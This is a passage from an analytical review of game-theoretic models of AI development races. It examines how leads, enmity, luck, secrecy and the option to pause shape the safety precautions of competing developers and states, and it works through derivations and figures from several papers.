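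The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more to the outcome. Under no information, the equilibrium safety level is multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), where e is enmity and γ is the weight on the winner's precautions. If enmity is 1 and both developers' precautions count equally, safety falls by half. Each developer still gives up performance to take precautions, but if it loses, they only make its rival's victory safer, which is worth nothing to it. At an enmity of 0.5, safety falls by only a quarter, because the developer places some value on a rival's safe victory.

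For public information, Emery-Xu and colleagues rely on simulations, in which risk also rises with the loser's share. The loser is usually the weaker developer and takes fewer precautions, so giving it more influence lowers safety directly, as well as weakening both developers' incentives. Under private information, very weak developers may become more careful because their precautions now count even when they lose, but the extra carelessness of stronger developers outweighs this. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that policymakers in this situation focus more on the strongest developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

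Averaging the safety levels may understate the danger from a careless loser. If one developer takes full precautions and the other takes none, their equally weighted average safety is 0.5, which implies a 50 percent chance of disaster. If both ran their systems and either could cause a disaster alone, disaster would be certain.

### How much a small lead matters

Emery-Xu and colleagues give no general formula for safety under public information when luck plays a part, but the equilibrium is easy to derive from their payoffs and winning probability. The derivation and figures below are not from their paper.

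Let P be the leader's probability of winning, and let s_L and s_F be the safety levels of the leader and the follower. If the leader raises its safety by a small amount ε, its victories become safer, which is worth εP. Its chance of winning falls by εmP(1 − P), and each victory it loses costs it s_L − (1 − e)s_F. The gain and the cost are equal when

s_L − (1 − e)s_F = 1/(m(1 − P)).

The same reasoning for the follower gives

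s_F − (1 − e)s_L = 1/(mP).

These conditions apply as long as neither developer has reached full safety.

Suppose that decisiveness is 4 and enmity is 1. If the developers are equally capable, each wins half the time, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If the leader wins 60 percent of the time, its safety level is 0.625 and the follower's is about 0.417. To win that often, the leader needs a score about 0.10 higher than the follower's. Its extra safety lowers its score by about 0.21, so its lead in capability must be about 0.31. The risk of disaster is then about 46 percent, and slightly more than half of it comes from the follower. If the leader wins 70 percent of the time, its lead in capability is about 0.69 and the risk is about 31 percent.

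At an enmity of 1, the results can be written in terms of the leader's odds of winning, r = P/(1 − P):

Δ = (r − 1/r + ln r)/m and risk = 1 − (r + 1/r)/m.

The table applies these formulas at two levels of decisiveness and compares them with the 2016 model. (With a lead of 1 and a decisiveness of 4, the leader has reached full safety, so only the follower's condition applies.)

| Lead | Decisiveness 4 | Decisiveness 20 | Highest score always wins |
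|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 88% | 90% |
| 0.31 | 46% | 75% | 69% |
| 0.69 | 31% | 42% | 31% |
| 1 | 15% | 14% | 0% |

The derivation agrees with the paper where the two can be compared. As decisiveness grows, the risk approaches 1 − Δ, the 2016 result for an enmity of 1. At a fixed lead of Δ = 0.5, the risk rises from about 40 percent at a decisiveness of 4 to 59 percent at 20, then falls towards 50 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues found a similar slight fall in their simulations.

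In the 2016 model, a leader whose lead shrinks by 0.1 becomes 10 percentage points more likely to cause a disaster, whether the lead started at 0.1 or 0.9. But at a decisiveness of 4, a drop from 0.1 to 0 raises the risk by less than half a percentage point, while a drop from 0.69 to 0.59 raises it by about five points.

The leader still takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, with its safety level falling from 0.625 to 0.5 as the lead goes from 0.31 to zero. But the follower's safety level rises from 0.417 to 0.5 over the same interval. Near a tie, each developer wins about half the time and their safety levels change by nearly equal amounts in opposite directions, so the overall risk hardly changes.

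If the developers differ only in capability, the risk curve is flat where their capabilities are equal, at any level of enmity. A tiny lead for one developer must have the same effect on risk as the same lead for the other, so risk can't rise in one direction and fall in the other. The 2016 model is an exception because its risk has a sharp peak at a tie. The curve also might not be flat there if one developer were more hostile or more afraid of a disaster than the other.

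The flat part of the curve also narrows as luck matters less. At a decisiveness of 20, risk rises by about two percentage points as the lead shrinks from 0.1 to zero, but losing the same amount of lead slightly further from a tie adds several times as much risk. A small change in the lead is therefore unimportant only if the gap between the developers is small relative to the amount of luck in the race.

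The results may be different if developers can't adjust their safety gradually. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause, which is fully safe, or race, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly equal and neither fears a catastrophe enough to pause, both race, so a slightly narrower gap makes no difference. But if a narrower gap moves them from pausing to racing, the risk jumps.

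Roussel and colleagues also find that moderate uncertainty makes pausing rational in a wider range of conditions. They describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their model it works much like low decisiveness, because it makes each state less sure that racing would bring victory.

If enmity is low, luck can make a narrower lead reduce risk. Suppose decisiveness is 4 and enmity is 0.5. By the conditions above, two developers who are exactly level both take full precautions, so there is no risk. With a lead of 0.35, the leader still takes full precautions, but the follower wins only three races in ten. It therefore has less to lose from carelessness and cuts its safety to about 0.86, which creates a risk of about 4 percent.

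## Models in which the follower takes the greater risk

When luck plays a part in a race, a careless follower sometimes wins and causes a disaster. In Stafford and colleagues' model, being behind can itself lead a follower to deploy a dangerous technology, and the race can become much safer if the follower catches up.

### Waiting or deploying

Two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and can see the other's level as well as its own. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level, whatever its rival does.

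In each period, a state can wait or deploy. At level 1, it has only one version of the technology to deploy. At level 2, it can choose between a strong version and a weaker one. The weaker version is no more powerful than the level-1 state's version, but it is safer because the level-2 state understands it better. At level 3, the state has mastered the technology and can use it to win without risking a disaster.

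Versions of a technology can differ in how a state uses it as well as in its design. President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This made a quick response more certain, but he knew it also made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

Below level 3, an attempt to deploy can win the race, cause a shared disaster, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. A disaster is more likely if a state deploys the strongest version it can build. If both states deploy in the same period, the one with the more powerful version goes first, and a coin toss settles ties. A leader may therefore deploy a riskier version than it would like, to win before the follower can cause a disaster.

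The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, where e is enmity, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. These are the payoffs of the 2016 model with 1 subtracted from each. Since e is always below 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

Stafford and colleagues look for Nash equilibria in which both states follow the same rule and base their choices only on the current levels of knowledge. When there are several, they report the one with the lowest risk, so their results describe the best case.

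### When the follower gambles

The paper, a preliminary draft, includes a map showing when a race is safer with a gap (one state at level 2 and the other at level 1) and when it is safer with both states at level 2. The map doesn't show how large the risks are, so the figures below come from solving the model at four points on it.

Suppose a level-1 state's attempt has a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster. A level-2 state can deploy the weaker version, with a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of disaster. It prefers this to its strong version, which would raise the chance of winning to only 14 percent and the chance of disaster to 11 percent. Learning is slow, with a 1 percent chance of moving up in each period.

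| Enmity | Behaviour while one state is behind | Overall risk with a gap | Overall risk once level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Both wait | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | Both wait | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | Follower waits, leader deploys weaker version | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | Follower deploys, leader deploys weaker version | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.9, the follower deploys even though it is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. If it waits, the leader will probably win, which is nearly as bad for the follower as a disaster. When one of the leader's attempts ends the race, the follower loses 0.91 on average. When one of its own attempts ends the race, it loses only 0.79, because it wins in 3 of every 14 such cases. The follower therefore causes most of the disasters. If it catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1 percent chance of disaster instead of 11 percent,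 and the overall risk falls from 41 percent to about 7 percent.

At an enmity of 0.5, the follower loses only 0.54 on average when the leader ends the race, so it waits. It starts to gamble when enmity reaches about 0.8.

The race becomes more dangerous when a patient follower catches up. At an enmity of 0.5 the increase is tiny, because the leader was already deploying the weaker version before the follower began to do so too. The increase is larger at an enmity of 0.15. The leader is willing to wait for level 3 while it is ahead, because it has a good chance of getting there first. Once the states are tied, neither is confident enough to wait, and the risk doubles. At an enmity of 0.1, losing is so bearable that both states wait for level 3 even when they are tied.

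The follower also needs a reasonable chance of winning. If its attempts succeeded only 0.5 percent of the time instead of 3 percent, it would wait even at an enmity of 0.9. Stafford and colleagues combine the two requirements by multiplying enmity by the chance that a level-1 attempt ends the race, whether in victory or disaster. If the product is above a threshold, the race is more dangerous when there is a gap between the states. If it is lower, but still more than twice the disaster risk of the weaker version, the race is more dangerous when the states are level. If it is lower still, neither state deploys before level 3. In the example, the threshold is about 0.11, and twice the weaker version's risk is 0.02.

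They prove this pattern for cases where the weaker version is safe enough, the strongest version's risk is neither very low nor very high, and learning is either slow or fast enough. Their calculations suggest that it holds more widely. It also holds when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, and when there are more than two states. With three states and intermediate values of enmity and performance, the safest arrangement can be two leaders and one follower.

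### Which assumption reverses the result

Stafford and colleagues' model gives different results from the 2016 model mainly because its follower can win without first overtaking the leader. In the 2016 model, the leader can make the follower's gamble pointless by limiting its own safety to Δ/e. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the leader can deploy first, but if its attempt fails, the follower can still try.

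If the follower in the example had no chance of winning from level 1, it would have no reason to deploy, because an attempt could only fail or cause a disaster. At an enmity of 0.9, the overall risk would be about 6.7 percent with a gap between the states and 6.8 percent without one. A narrower lead would again increase the risk, though only slightly.

Stafford and colleagues describe their assumptions about how the race ends as crucial. If the race instead ended when one side got so far ahead that the other gave up, they think states would cut the most corners when the follower was close to giving up.

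The reversal also depends on states being careful once they are level. In the 2016 model, two equal developers keep cutting precautions to get ahead of each other until neither takes any. In the example, a state could gain an advantage over an equal rival only by switching to the strong version, which would add 10 percentage points to its chance of causing a disaster and only one to its chance of winning. If states could give up safety in small steps, they might find some smaller cut worthwhile, and catching up would then reduce the risk by less.

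### Risk compensation

Making the strongest version slightly safer can also make the race more dangerous, because a state that would otherwise have waited or used the weaker version may decide to deploy the strongest one. This is a form of risk compensation.

Stafford and colleagues illustrate this with an enmity of 0.3 and a race in which one competitor starts ahead. They set the weaker version's chance of causing a disaster at 5 percent and vary the risk of the strongest version.

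If that risk is below about 17 percent, both states always deploy the strongest version they can. Between about 17 and 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the follower waits, the leader deploys the weaker version, and both deploy the strongest version only if the follower catches up. Above about 20 percent, both can wait while the gap lasts and deploy the weaker version if the follower catches up.

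The paper shows the resulting risks only on a chart, but they can be calculated from the model. The overall risk is about 18 percent just below the first threshold and about 9 percent just above it. Past the second threshold, it drops to about 4 percent.

Suppose researchers cut the strongest version's risk of disaster from 22 percent to 16 percent. Both states now deploy that version immediately, and the overall risk rises from about 4 percent to 17 percent. Nobody would be worse off if the states carried on as before. Further work on the strongest version would lower the overall risk, but couldn't by itself bring it back to about 4 percent. Even if that version became as safe as the weaker one, the overall risk would still be about 5 percent, because the states would no longer wait for a technology with no risk.

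The same improvement helps when enmity is high. At an enmity of 0.6, both states would already deploy a version with a 22 percent risk, so the improvement cannot make them less cautious. Cutting the version's risk to 16 percent lowers the overall risk from about 24 percent to 17 percent. Reducing enmity never increases risk in this model, but it makes small safety improvements more likely to backfire.

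In this example, a follower's progress can also be much more dangerous than in the table. At an enmity of 0.3, with an 18 percent risk from the strongest version, the overall risk rises from about 9 percent to 19 percent when the follower catches up. The follower is too cautious to deploy while it is behind, but once the states are level, both deploy the strongest version.

The drop at the second threshold depends on what the states expect of each other. When the strongest version carries a 22 percent risk, two level states could each hold back if they trusted the other to do the same. If each expected the other to deploy it, both would, and the overall risk at the start would be about 10 percent instead of 4 percent. The sudden jumps also depend on the states having only a few versions to choose from. With more versions, they would probably respond to safety improvements more gradually.

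Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which they say the major military powers have avoided fielding because they fear terrible mistakes. A partial improvement in safety might persuade governments to deploy these weapons while the risk is still substantial. The paper therefore suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they can greatly reduce the danger. Researchers could also work on the safety of a less powerful version, to give states a reason to choose it over the strongest one.

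That advice is hard to follow without knowing what the states would do otherwise. A researcher who delays a result because enmity seems low might leave two reckless states with a more dangerous technology than necessary.

### Followers who give up and followers who gamble

Economists studying patent races had already described followers who give up and followers who take bigger risks.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, consider two players who take turns to advance towards a finishing line. The rival of the eventual winner can see that any effort to catch up would fail, so it stops trying, and the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner's behaviour only in the first stage, if at all.

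*Patent Races and Market Structure*, Vickers's (1985) doctoral thesis, explains that the advantage in a race depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research, as well as on its distance from the finishing line. An established monopolist may value a new patent more than a newcomer does, because the patent protects profits it already has. The monopolist can therefore discourage a newcomer that is just as close to the finish.

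That model involves no luck, but Vickers also studies a kind of tug-of-war in which progress is uncertain and the first player to get a set number of stages ahead wins. The players compete hard only when they are close. Once one pulls ahead, both reduce their effort without stopping completely, and the leader becomes very likely to win.

A follower that wants to stay in the race may do better by gambling. In *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral 2003), firms choose between a steady technology and an erratic one. Under certain conditions, the leader chooses the steady technology and the follower, which has little to lose, chooses the erratic one. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* reaches a similar conclusion for two-stage research. The leader invests more, but the follower is more likely to choose a riskier path that takes the same effort on average.

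In Cabral and Anderson's *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, players can change how variable their progress is without changing its average. Patient players are cautious when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind. People may behave similarly. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

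*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) combines giving up and gambling in one model. Two players pay a running cost to stay in a contest. Each can make steady progress or try a risky move that might take it forward or set it back. The leader may win at any moment, so the follower has to catch up before then. The follower drops out for good if it falls too far behind. Until then, it always chooses the risky move, even if that move gives less progress on average than the steady one.

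The follower stays in the contest from further behind if the prize is large compared with the running cost, and drops out sooner if the risky move is a poor one. If the risky move's outcome did not vary, the follower would leave as soon as it fell even slightly behind, because gambling is its only way to recover.

The leader can also take the risky move when the follower is close to dropping out. This happens if the risky move gives slightly more progress on average than the steady one, but not enough to be worthwhile without a rival. A lucky result drives the follower out, and an unlucky one still leaves the leader well ahead.

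In Liu's model, the follower keeps gambling, without becoming more careful as it gets closer, until it draws level. Whichever player then falls behind starts gambling instead. Helping a follower that is about to drop out could therefore keep it in the contest, but it would go on gambling. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the follower becomes safer when it catches up because it gains a safer way to reach the same performance.

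In AI race models, fear of a shared disaster also restrains the follower. In Liu's contest, the follower loses only progress if a gamble fails, so it will take even a very bad bet. If failure could destroy both players, a follower with low enmity toward the leader would refuse the same bet. The economics of patent races helps explain why a follower might gamble, but it is a poor guide to how often a developer would gamble when failure could be catastrophic.

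### A choice between racing and pausing

Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually all economically important work. In their model, two states each choose once whether to pause safely or race. A state that races moves faster than a rival that pauses, but if the racing state wins, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

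In the 2016 model, a disaster is never worse for a developer than a hated rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues allow a catastrophe to be much worse. Their parameter C measures how bad a catastrophe is relative to the value of a safe win, so a state with C = 2 considers a catastrophe twice as bad as a safe win is good.

Whether a state pauses depends on how likely it would be to lose if both paused. Call that probability L. If the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty about the outcome, a state facing a rival that pauses will also pause when

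C ≥ 5.18L − 1.

If the rival races, the state pauses only when

C ≥ 19.7L − 1.

These are the paper's formulas with its values for low uncertainty filled in. A state that expects to lose has more to gain from speed, so it must fear catastrophe more before it will pause. The second condition is stricter because a state that pauses while its rival races gives up much of its chance of winning.

Suppose C is 2 for both states and the leader is ahead by 0.2 on the paper's scale. The leader would then win 88 percent of the time if both paused, so L is 0.12 for the leader and 0.88 for the follower. The leader pauses even if its rival races, because pausing in that case requires a C of only about 1.35. The follower would need a C of about 3.56 to match the leader's pause, so it races. The follower then wins 38 percent of the time, and the overall risk of catastrophe is about 6 percent. Roussel and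 colleagues call this "subversion".

More uncertainty makes the follower less keen to race because it reduces the advantage a state gets from racing. If the paper's measure of uncertainty is doubled, the follower will match a pause when C is at least about 1.57, so with a C of 2, both states pause and the risk disappears. A smaller advantage for the winner also makes pausing more attractive.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' fear of losing control has grown since 2023. They point to open letters, opinion polls, the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the founding of national AI safety institutes. This is reasonable evidence of greater concern, but it doesn't show whether governments now fear a catastrophe more than they value winning, or by how much. The model's predictions depend on that comparison.

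The follower in this model can win from behind, as in Stafford and colleagues' model, but catching up doesn't necessarily make the race safer. If C is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader pauses, the follower races, and the overall risk is about 3 percent. If the follower catches up, both states race and the risk rises to 15 percent.

If C is 2 and a lead of 0.2 disappears, each state would pause if it expected the other to pause, and race if it expected the other to race. The same progress by the follower could therefore lower the risk from about 6 percent to zero or raise it to 15 percent, depending on whether the states trust each other to pause.

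## Models in which developers can pause, wait and respond

Developers in the 2016 model and in Roussel and colleagues' model choose only once, so a leader can't pause, see whether its rival does too, let safety research catch up and then resume. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any moment and respond to each other's progress. In their model, a leader is more willing to hold back if the follower is close behind.

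### Racing and pacing

A firm's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total progress it has made. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g, less than 1. There is no danger while the leader's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, meaning the chance of a disaster per unit of time, stays constant or rises as the leader gets further above the threshold.

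When the leader pauses above the threshold, its existing systems are still ahead of safety, so the danger continues until the threshold catches up with them.

A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain if they advance together. Development costs nothing, and the firms ignore any harm a disaster would do to other people. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier for firms that cared about this harm.

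They compare a racing strategy, in which both firms always go at full speed, with a pacing strategy. Under the pacing strategy, the follower races until it draws level, while the leader stops at a distance of its choosing above the threshold and waits. If the threshold reaches the leader first, the leader moves forward at the threshold's speed, without danger, until the follower catches up. If the follower arrives first, both firms pause until the threshold reaches them. After that, they advance together at the threshold's speed.

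The equilibrium strategy depends on the hazard. Suppose the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold. Two level firms that race instead of pacing advance faster by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is greater than this difference in growth, both prefer to pace.

Suppose one firm is ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. This sacrifice is larger because the rival no longer slows down in return. The leader slows down only if the hazard is greater than (1 − g)α.

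These two levels separate three regimes:

| Hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two levels | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

With α = 2, β = 1 and a threshold that moves at half of full speed, the hazard levels are 0.5 and 1 per unit of time, where one unit is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. If the hazard rises with distance, the same levels apply to what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally profitable.

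In the middle regime, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this alone. Fudenberg and Koh describe a leader exactly at the threshold, with a lead of 0.1 and an effective hazard of 0.9. If it slows down and the follower keeps racing after catching up, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. It would get 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it races. If the follower would instead pace after catching up, slowing down would be worth about 0.370 to the leader by their formula. The leader would give up the same lead in either case, so its choice depends on what it expects to happen once the firms are level.

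Faster safety progress makes pacing easier. If the threshold moves at 90 percent of full speed, the two levels fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But when the hazard rises in proportion to distance, a race remains possible even if the threshold moves almost as fast as the firms, because racing firms then pull ahead of safety so slowly that they face little danger for a long time.

The regimes describe firms that respond only to their current positions. If firms also remember what their rivals have done, they can threaten to race forever after any breach. When the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat can sustain pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing to racing. If profits grow fast enough, memory also lets the firms agree to take turns, with one racing while the other waits, and both earn more than they would by pacing. This takes them above the safety threshold even though they are cooperating.

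### What a narrower lead does

Under the pacing strategy, the leader chooses between keeping its lead by racing and letting the follower catch up so that both can pace. The wider its lead, the longer it has to hold back alone while the follower's growth cuts into its profits. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a leader that would race would still race if its lead were wider. Narrowing the lead can therefore make a leader switch from racing to pausing, but not the reverse.

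The table shows how much this can matter. It comes from solving the model with a constant hazard of 0.9, a discount rate of 3 and the same values as before (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5).

| Leader's distance above safety | Widest lead at which it holds back | Chance of disaster if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0% |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 3.5% |
| 0.04 | 0.05 | 7% |
| More than 0.062 | It always races | – |

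Suppose the leader is 0.03 above the threshold with a lead of 0.1. It races forever, and a disaster is eventually certain. If the lead is 0.05 instead and everything else is the same, the leader pauses at once. The follower draws level after 0.05 units of time, both wait another 0.01 units for the threshold to reach them, and the total chance of a disaster is about 5 percent.

A narrower lead doesn't shorten the pause needed from a given distance. At half speed, the threshold takes 0.06 units of time to rise by 0.03, however far back the follower is. The follower's position affects only how much of that time the leader spends waiting alone.

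When the hazard rises with the leader's distance above safety, the leader may race a little further before it pauses. The proof implies that a leader with a narrower lead stops no further above safety than one with a wider lead. Its pause may be shorter, but only because it stopped sooner and safety has less distance to close.

If the follower catches up with the leader, both firms can pause together, but only if they aren't too far above the threshold. In the example, the limit is 0.062. Beyond it, waiting for safety would take so long, and involve so much lost growth and continued danger, that both firms prefer to race. Catching up with a leader already past this limit therefore doesn't make the race any safer.

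In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so while the follower is behind, it can race to catch up without making a disaster more likely. It also has a reason to hurry, since a slower follower would make the leader less willing to wait. In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, a follower can cause most of the disasters. If a less capable system could cause a disaster because its developer had ignored known precautions, the follower's racing would add a danger that Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out.

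In the model, the follower's progress either lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. It has no effect if both firms follow the racing strategy. It also has no effect on a leader at the threshold when the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, because that leader paces regardless of the size of its lead.

This result doesn't refute the common argument that a wide lead gives a developer time for safety work. That argument usually assumes a finishing line, which the leader can still cross first after a pause. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finishing line, and firms earn profits until a disaster occurs. The threshold also rises at the same speed whether or not the leader pauses, so the leader can't use the time to speed up safety research. Their result shows that a firm may have no reason to pause even when its lead is wide enough to allow it.

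### Hidden progress

In the cases described so far, each firm can see what the other can do. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop systems internally and deploy them after a fixed delay. Until deployment, a system earns no profit and creates no danger, and the rival doesn't know about it.

Suppose two equally capable firms are pacing and one begins to race in secret. If its rival detects this only after a delay L, the firm gains an extra (1 − g)L of capability in the meantime. The rival can then race too, but it never catches up. A longer delay therefore makes cheating more attractive.

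When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing is impossible whatever the delay. When it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is possible at any delay, because the danger alone is enough to deter cheating. Between these thresholds, pacing can survive only up to a maximum delay. With the values used above, that maximum is about 0.09 units of time for a constant hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 for a hazard of 0.9. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every delay, even when the hazard is high, because a firm can't reduce the danger by slowing down if a rival level with it is sure to race.

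Secrecy can make a one-shot race safer, but when firms can respond to each other it has a drawback that doesn't arise in one-shot models, because a firm can't punish a breach it hasn't detected. Fudenberg and Koh suggest reducing the delay in detection by placing outside evaluators inside AI firms, and name METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, as one that could do this. Their calculation assumes that the two firms start level, so it doesn't show how a follower would respond to a lead that was already hidden.

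### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, published two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm can stop only once. Two firms start level and advance at the same speed, so a lead appears only if one stops and the other continues. The firm that stopped can never catch up. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from having it, so a disaster is no longer possible once both firms have stopped.

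In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm whose rival has stopped continues as long as the proportional growth in its profit is greater than the hazard. In their leading example, firms compete for shares of a prize. A firm with 90 percent of the prize can increase its profit by at most a ninth, whereas a firm with 60 percent can increase it by up to two-thirds. The leader therefore has more reason to continue when its stopped rival is close. They assume more generally that a more advanced rival never weakens this incentive, so the leader goes at least as far when its lead is narrower.

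The later model reaches a different result partly because the follower can still catch up and join the pause. Its profit formula also gives a firm the same proportional gain from further progress no matter how close its rival is.

If the firms can see each other stop, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival's technology were frozen at the same level. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. Both firms also go at least as far as a firm would if its rival's technology had stayed at the starting level.

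Restraint is harder if firms notice a stop only after a delay. Each then wants the other to stop first, and if the delay is long enough, both may race until a disaster happens. If each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be irrational and never stop, rational firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. With moderate trust that the rival is rational, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. Shortening the delay can at first make an early stop harder to sustain, because it encourages each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped, but a short enough delay makes an early stop possible again.

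### Deploying before the technology is safe

A player may also deploy a dangerous technology because it expects its rival to do so otherwise. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two equally capable players, so neither has a lead to protect or spend. The first to deploy AGI takes a prize worth V if the system is safe, which happens with probability s. A catastrophe costs both players C, and deployment costs the leader I. If the loser gets none of the prize, the payoffs are

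leader: sV − (1 − s)C − I

follower: −(1 − s)C.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − s)C, appears in both lines, so it does not affect whether a player deploys first. The player does so if sV is greater than I.

Suppose the chance of safety is 80 percent, deployment costs 1 and a catastrophe costs 20. A player deploys if the prize is worth more than 1.25, but expects a net gain only if it is worth more than 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If the prize is worth 3, for example, a player that deploys expects to lose 2.6, but it would expect to lose 4 if its rival deployed instead. Raising the cost of a catastrophe to 100 moves the top of the region from 6.25 to 26.25, but each player still deploys if the prize is worth more than 1.25.

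The cancellation depends on both players being equally safe. A player that believes its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 75 percent has an extra reason to go first. If a catastrophe means a loss of 20, this difference is enough to make the player deploy even for a prize worth nothing. By the same formula, a player that thought its rival was safer would be more willing to let the rival win.

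Tan also assumes that if one player holds back, the other deploys immediately. One player's waiting then can't make the technology safer, even though the chance of safety rises with time in Tan's model. If each player could wait and could see the other waiting, the harm from a catastrophe would matter again. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found stable cooperation in an earlier model when the harm was large enough, but argues that their model describes players who haven't yet begun to race.

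Sharing the prize also weakens the incentive to deploy first. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 20, the suicide region disappears if the loser receives about 44 percent of the prize.

### How much of the speed comes from competition

Gan also assumes equally capable developers, but examines how fast they go and why. Each of three laboratories chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the prize against that rival by 2.5. Since all three choose the same share in equilibrium, the model can't show how a leader responds when a follower catches up.

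In Gan's main scenario, racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would put 0.06 percent into capability research and face a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan attributes 65 percent of this difference to the contest for the prize, but that figure is the average of two very different results. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement under a common rule. If each laboratory first has to count all the danger its own research adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, these shares fall to 69 and 20 percent.

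The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will take much larger risks for the same improvement in its chance of winning.

Gan assumes that racing laboratories devote half of their computing power to capability research, then makes the prize sensitive enough to speed to produce that share. The strength of the contest therefore comes from this assumption, not from real markets, and accounts for whatever part of the share the other causes can't. If the prize were half as sensitive to speed, the laboratories would devote about 8 percent of their computing power to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent.

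Requiring more safety work helps less than limiting speed. If every laboratory raises the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing laboratories also increase their capability research, from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also controlled their speed. Gan argues that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls and audits, would not slow the race, since it sets no limit on speed.

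A laboratory that slows down alone doesn't achieve much either. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as the one the rule would bring if it bound everyone. But the laboratories in Gan's model each choose one pace for the whole race, so the one that slows down can't threaten to speed up again if the others don't follow.

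## What experiments and real contests show about close races

The models differ on how the leader and the follower respond to the gap between them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han observed these responses directly by paying people to play a small AI race. Other researchers have measured risk-taking in weightlifting, motor racing and biology. Those contestants had much more at stake than the players did, but nobody in any of these studies could cause a shared disaster.

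### The model behind the experiment

The experiment builds on a race model that Han and colleagues published in 2020. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes the model's rules. Two developers compete over many rounds, and in each round a developer either pays for safety precautions or skips them and moves s times as fast. The developers share a small benefit from each round's products, and the first to finish takes a large prize. A developer that always skips precautions loses everything with probability p.

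In Han and colleagues' model, each developer follows one of two strategies, always safe or always unsafe, and sometimes switches by copying a developer whose strategy has a higher payoff. Strategies with high payoffs therefore spread through the population, even though the model doesn't assume that developers calculate their best choice.

Suppose the prize matters far more than the benefits from each round. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast as two safe ones, but lose the prize with probability p. Both would be better off safe if p is above 1 − 1/s. However, an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival, so the unsafe strategy spreads when p is below 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent. Between them, developers choose to be unsafe even though they would all do better if everyone were safe.

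If the prize is very distant, the benefits from each round matter more. Developers can then be too cautious when the risk is low, and regulators would do better to encourage speed. Cimpeanu and colleagues also found in simulations that unsafe strategies are less common when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few.

A developer in this model never changes its choice during a race, so the size of the lead doesn't affect its behaviour. In the experiment, players could respond to each other.

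### An experiment with pairs of players

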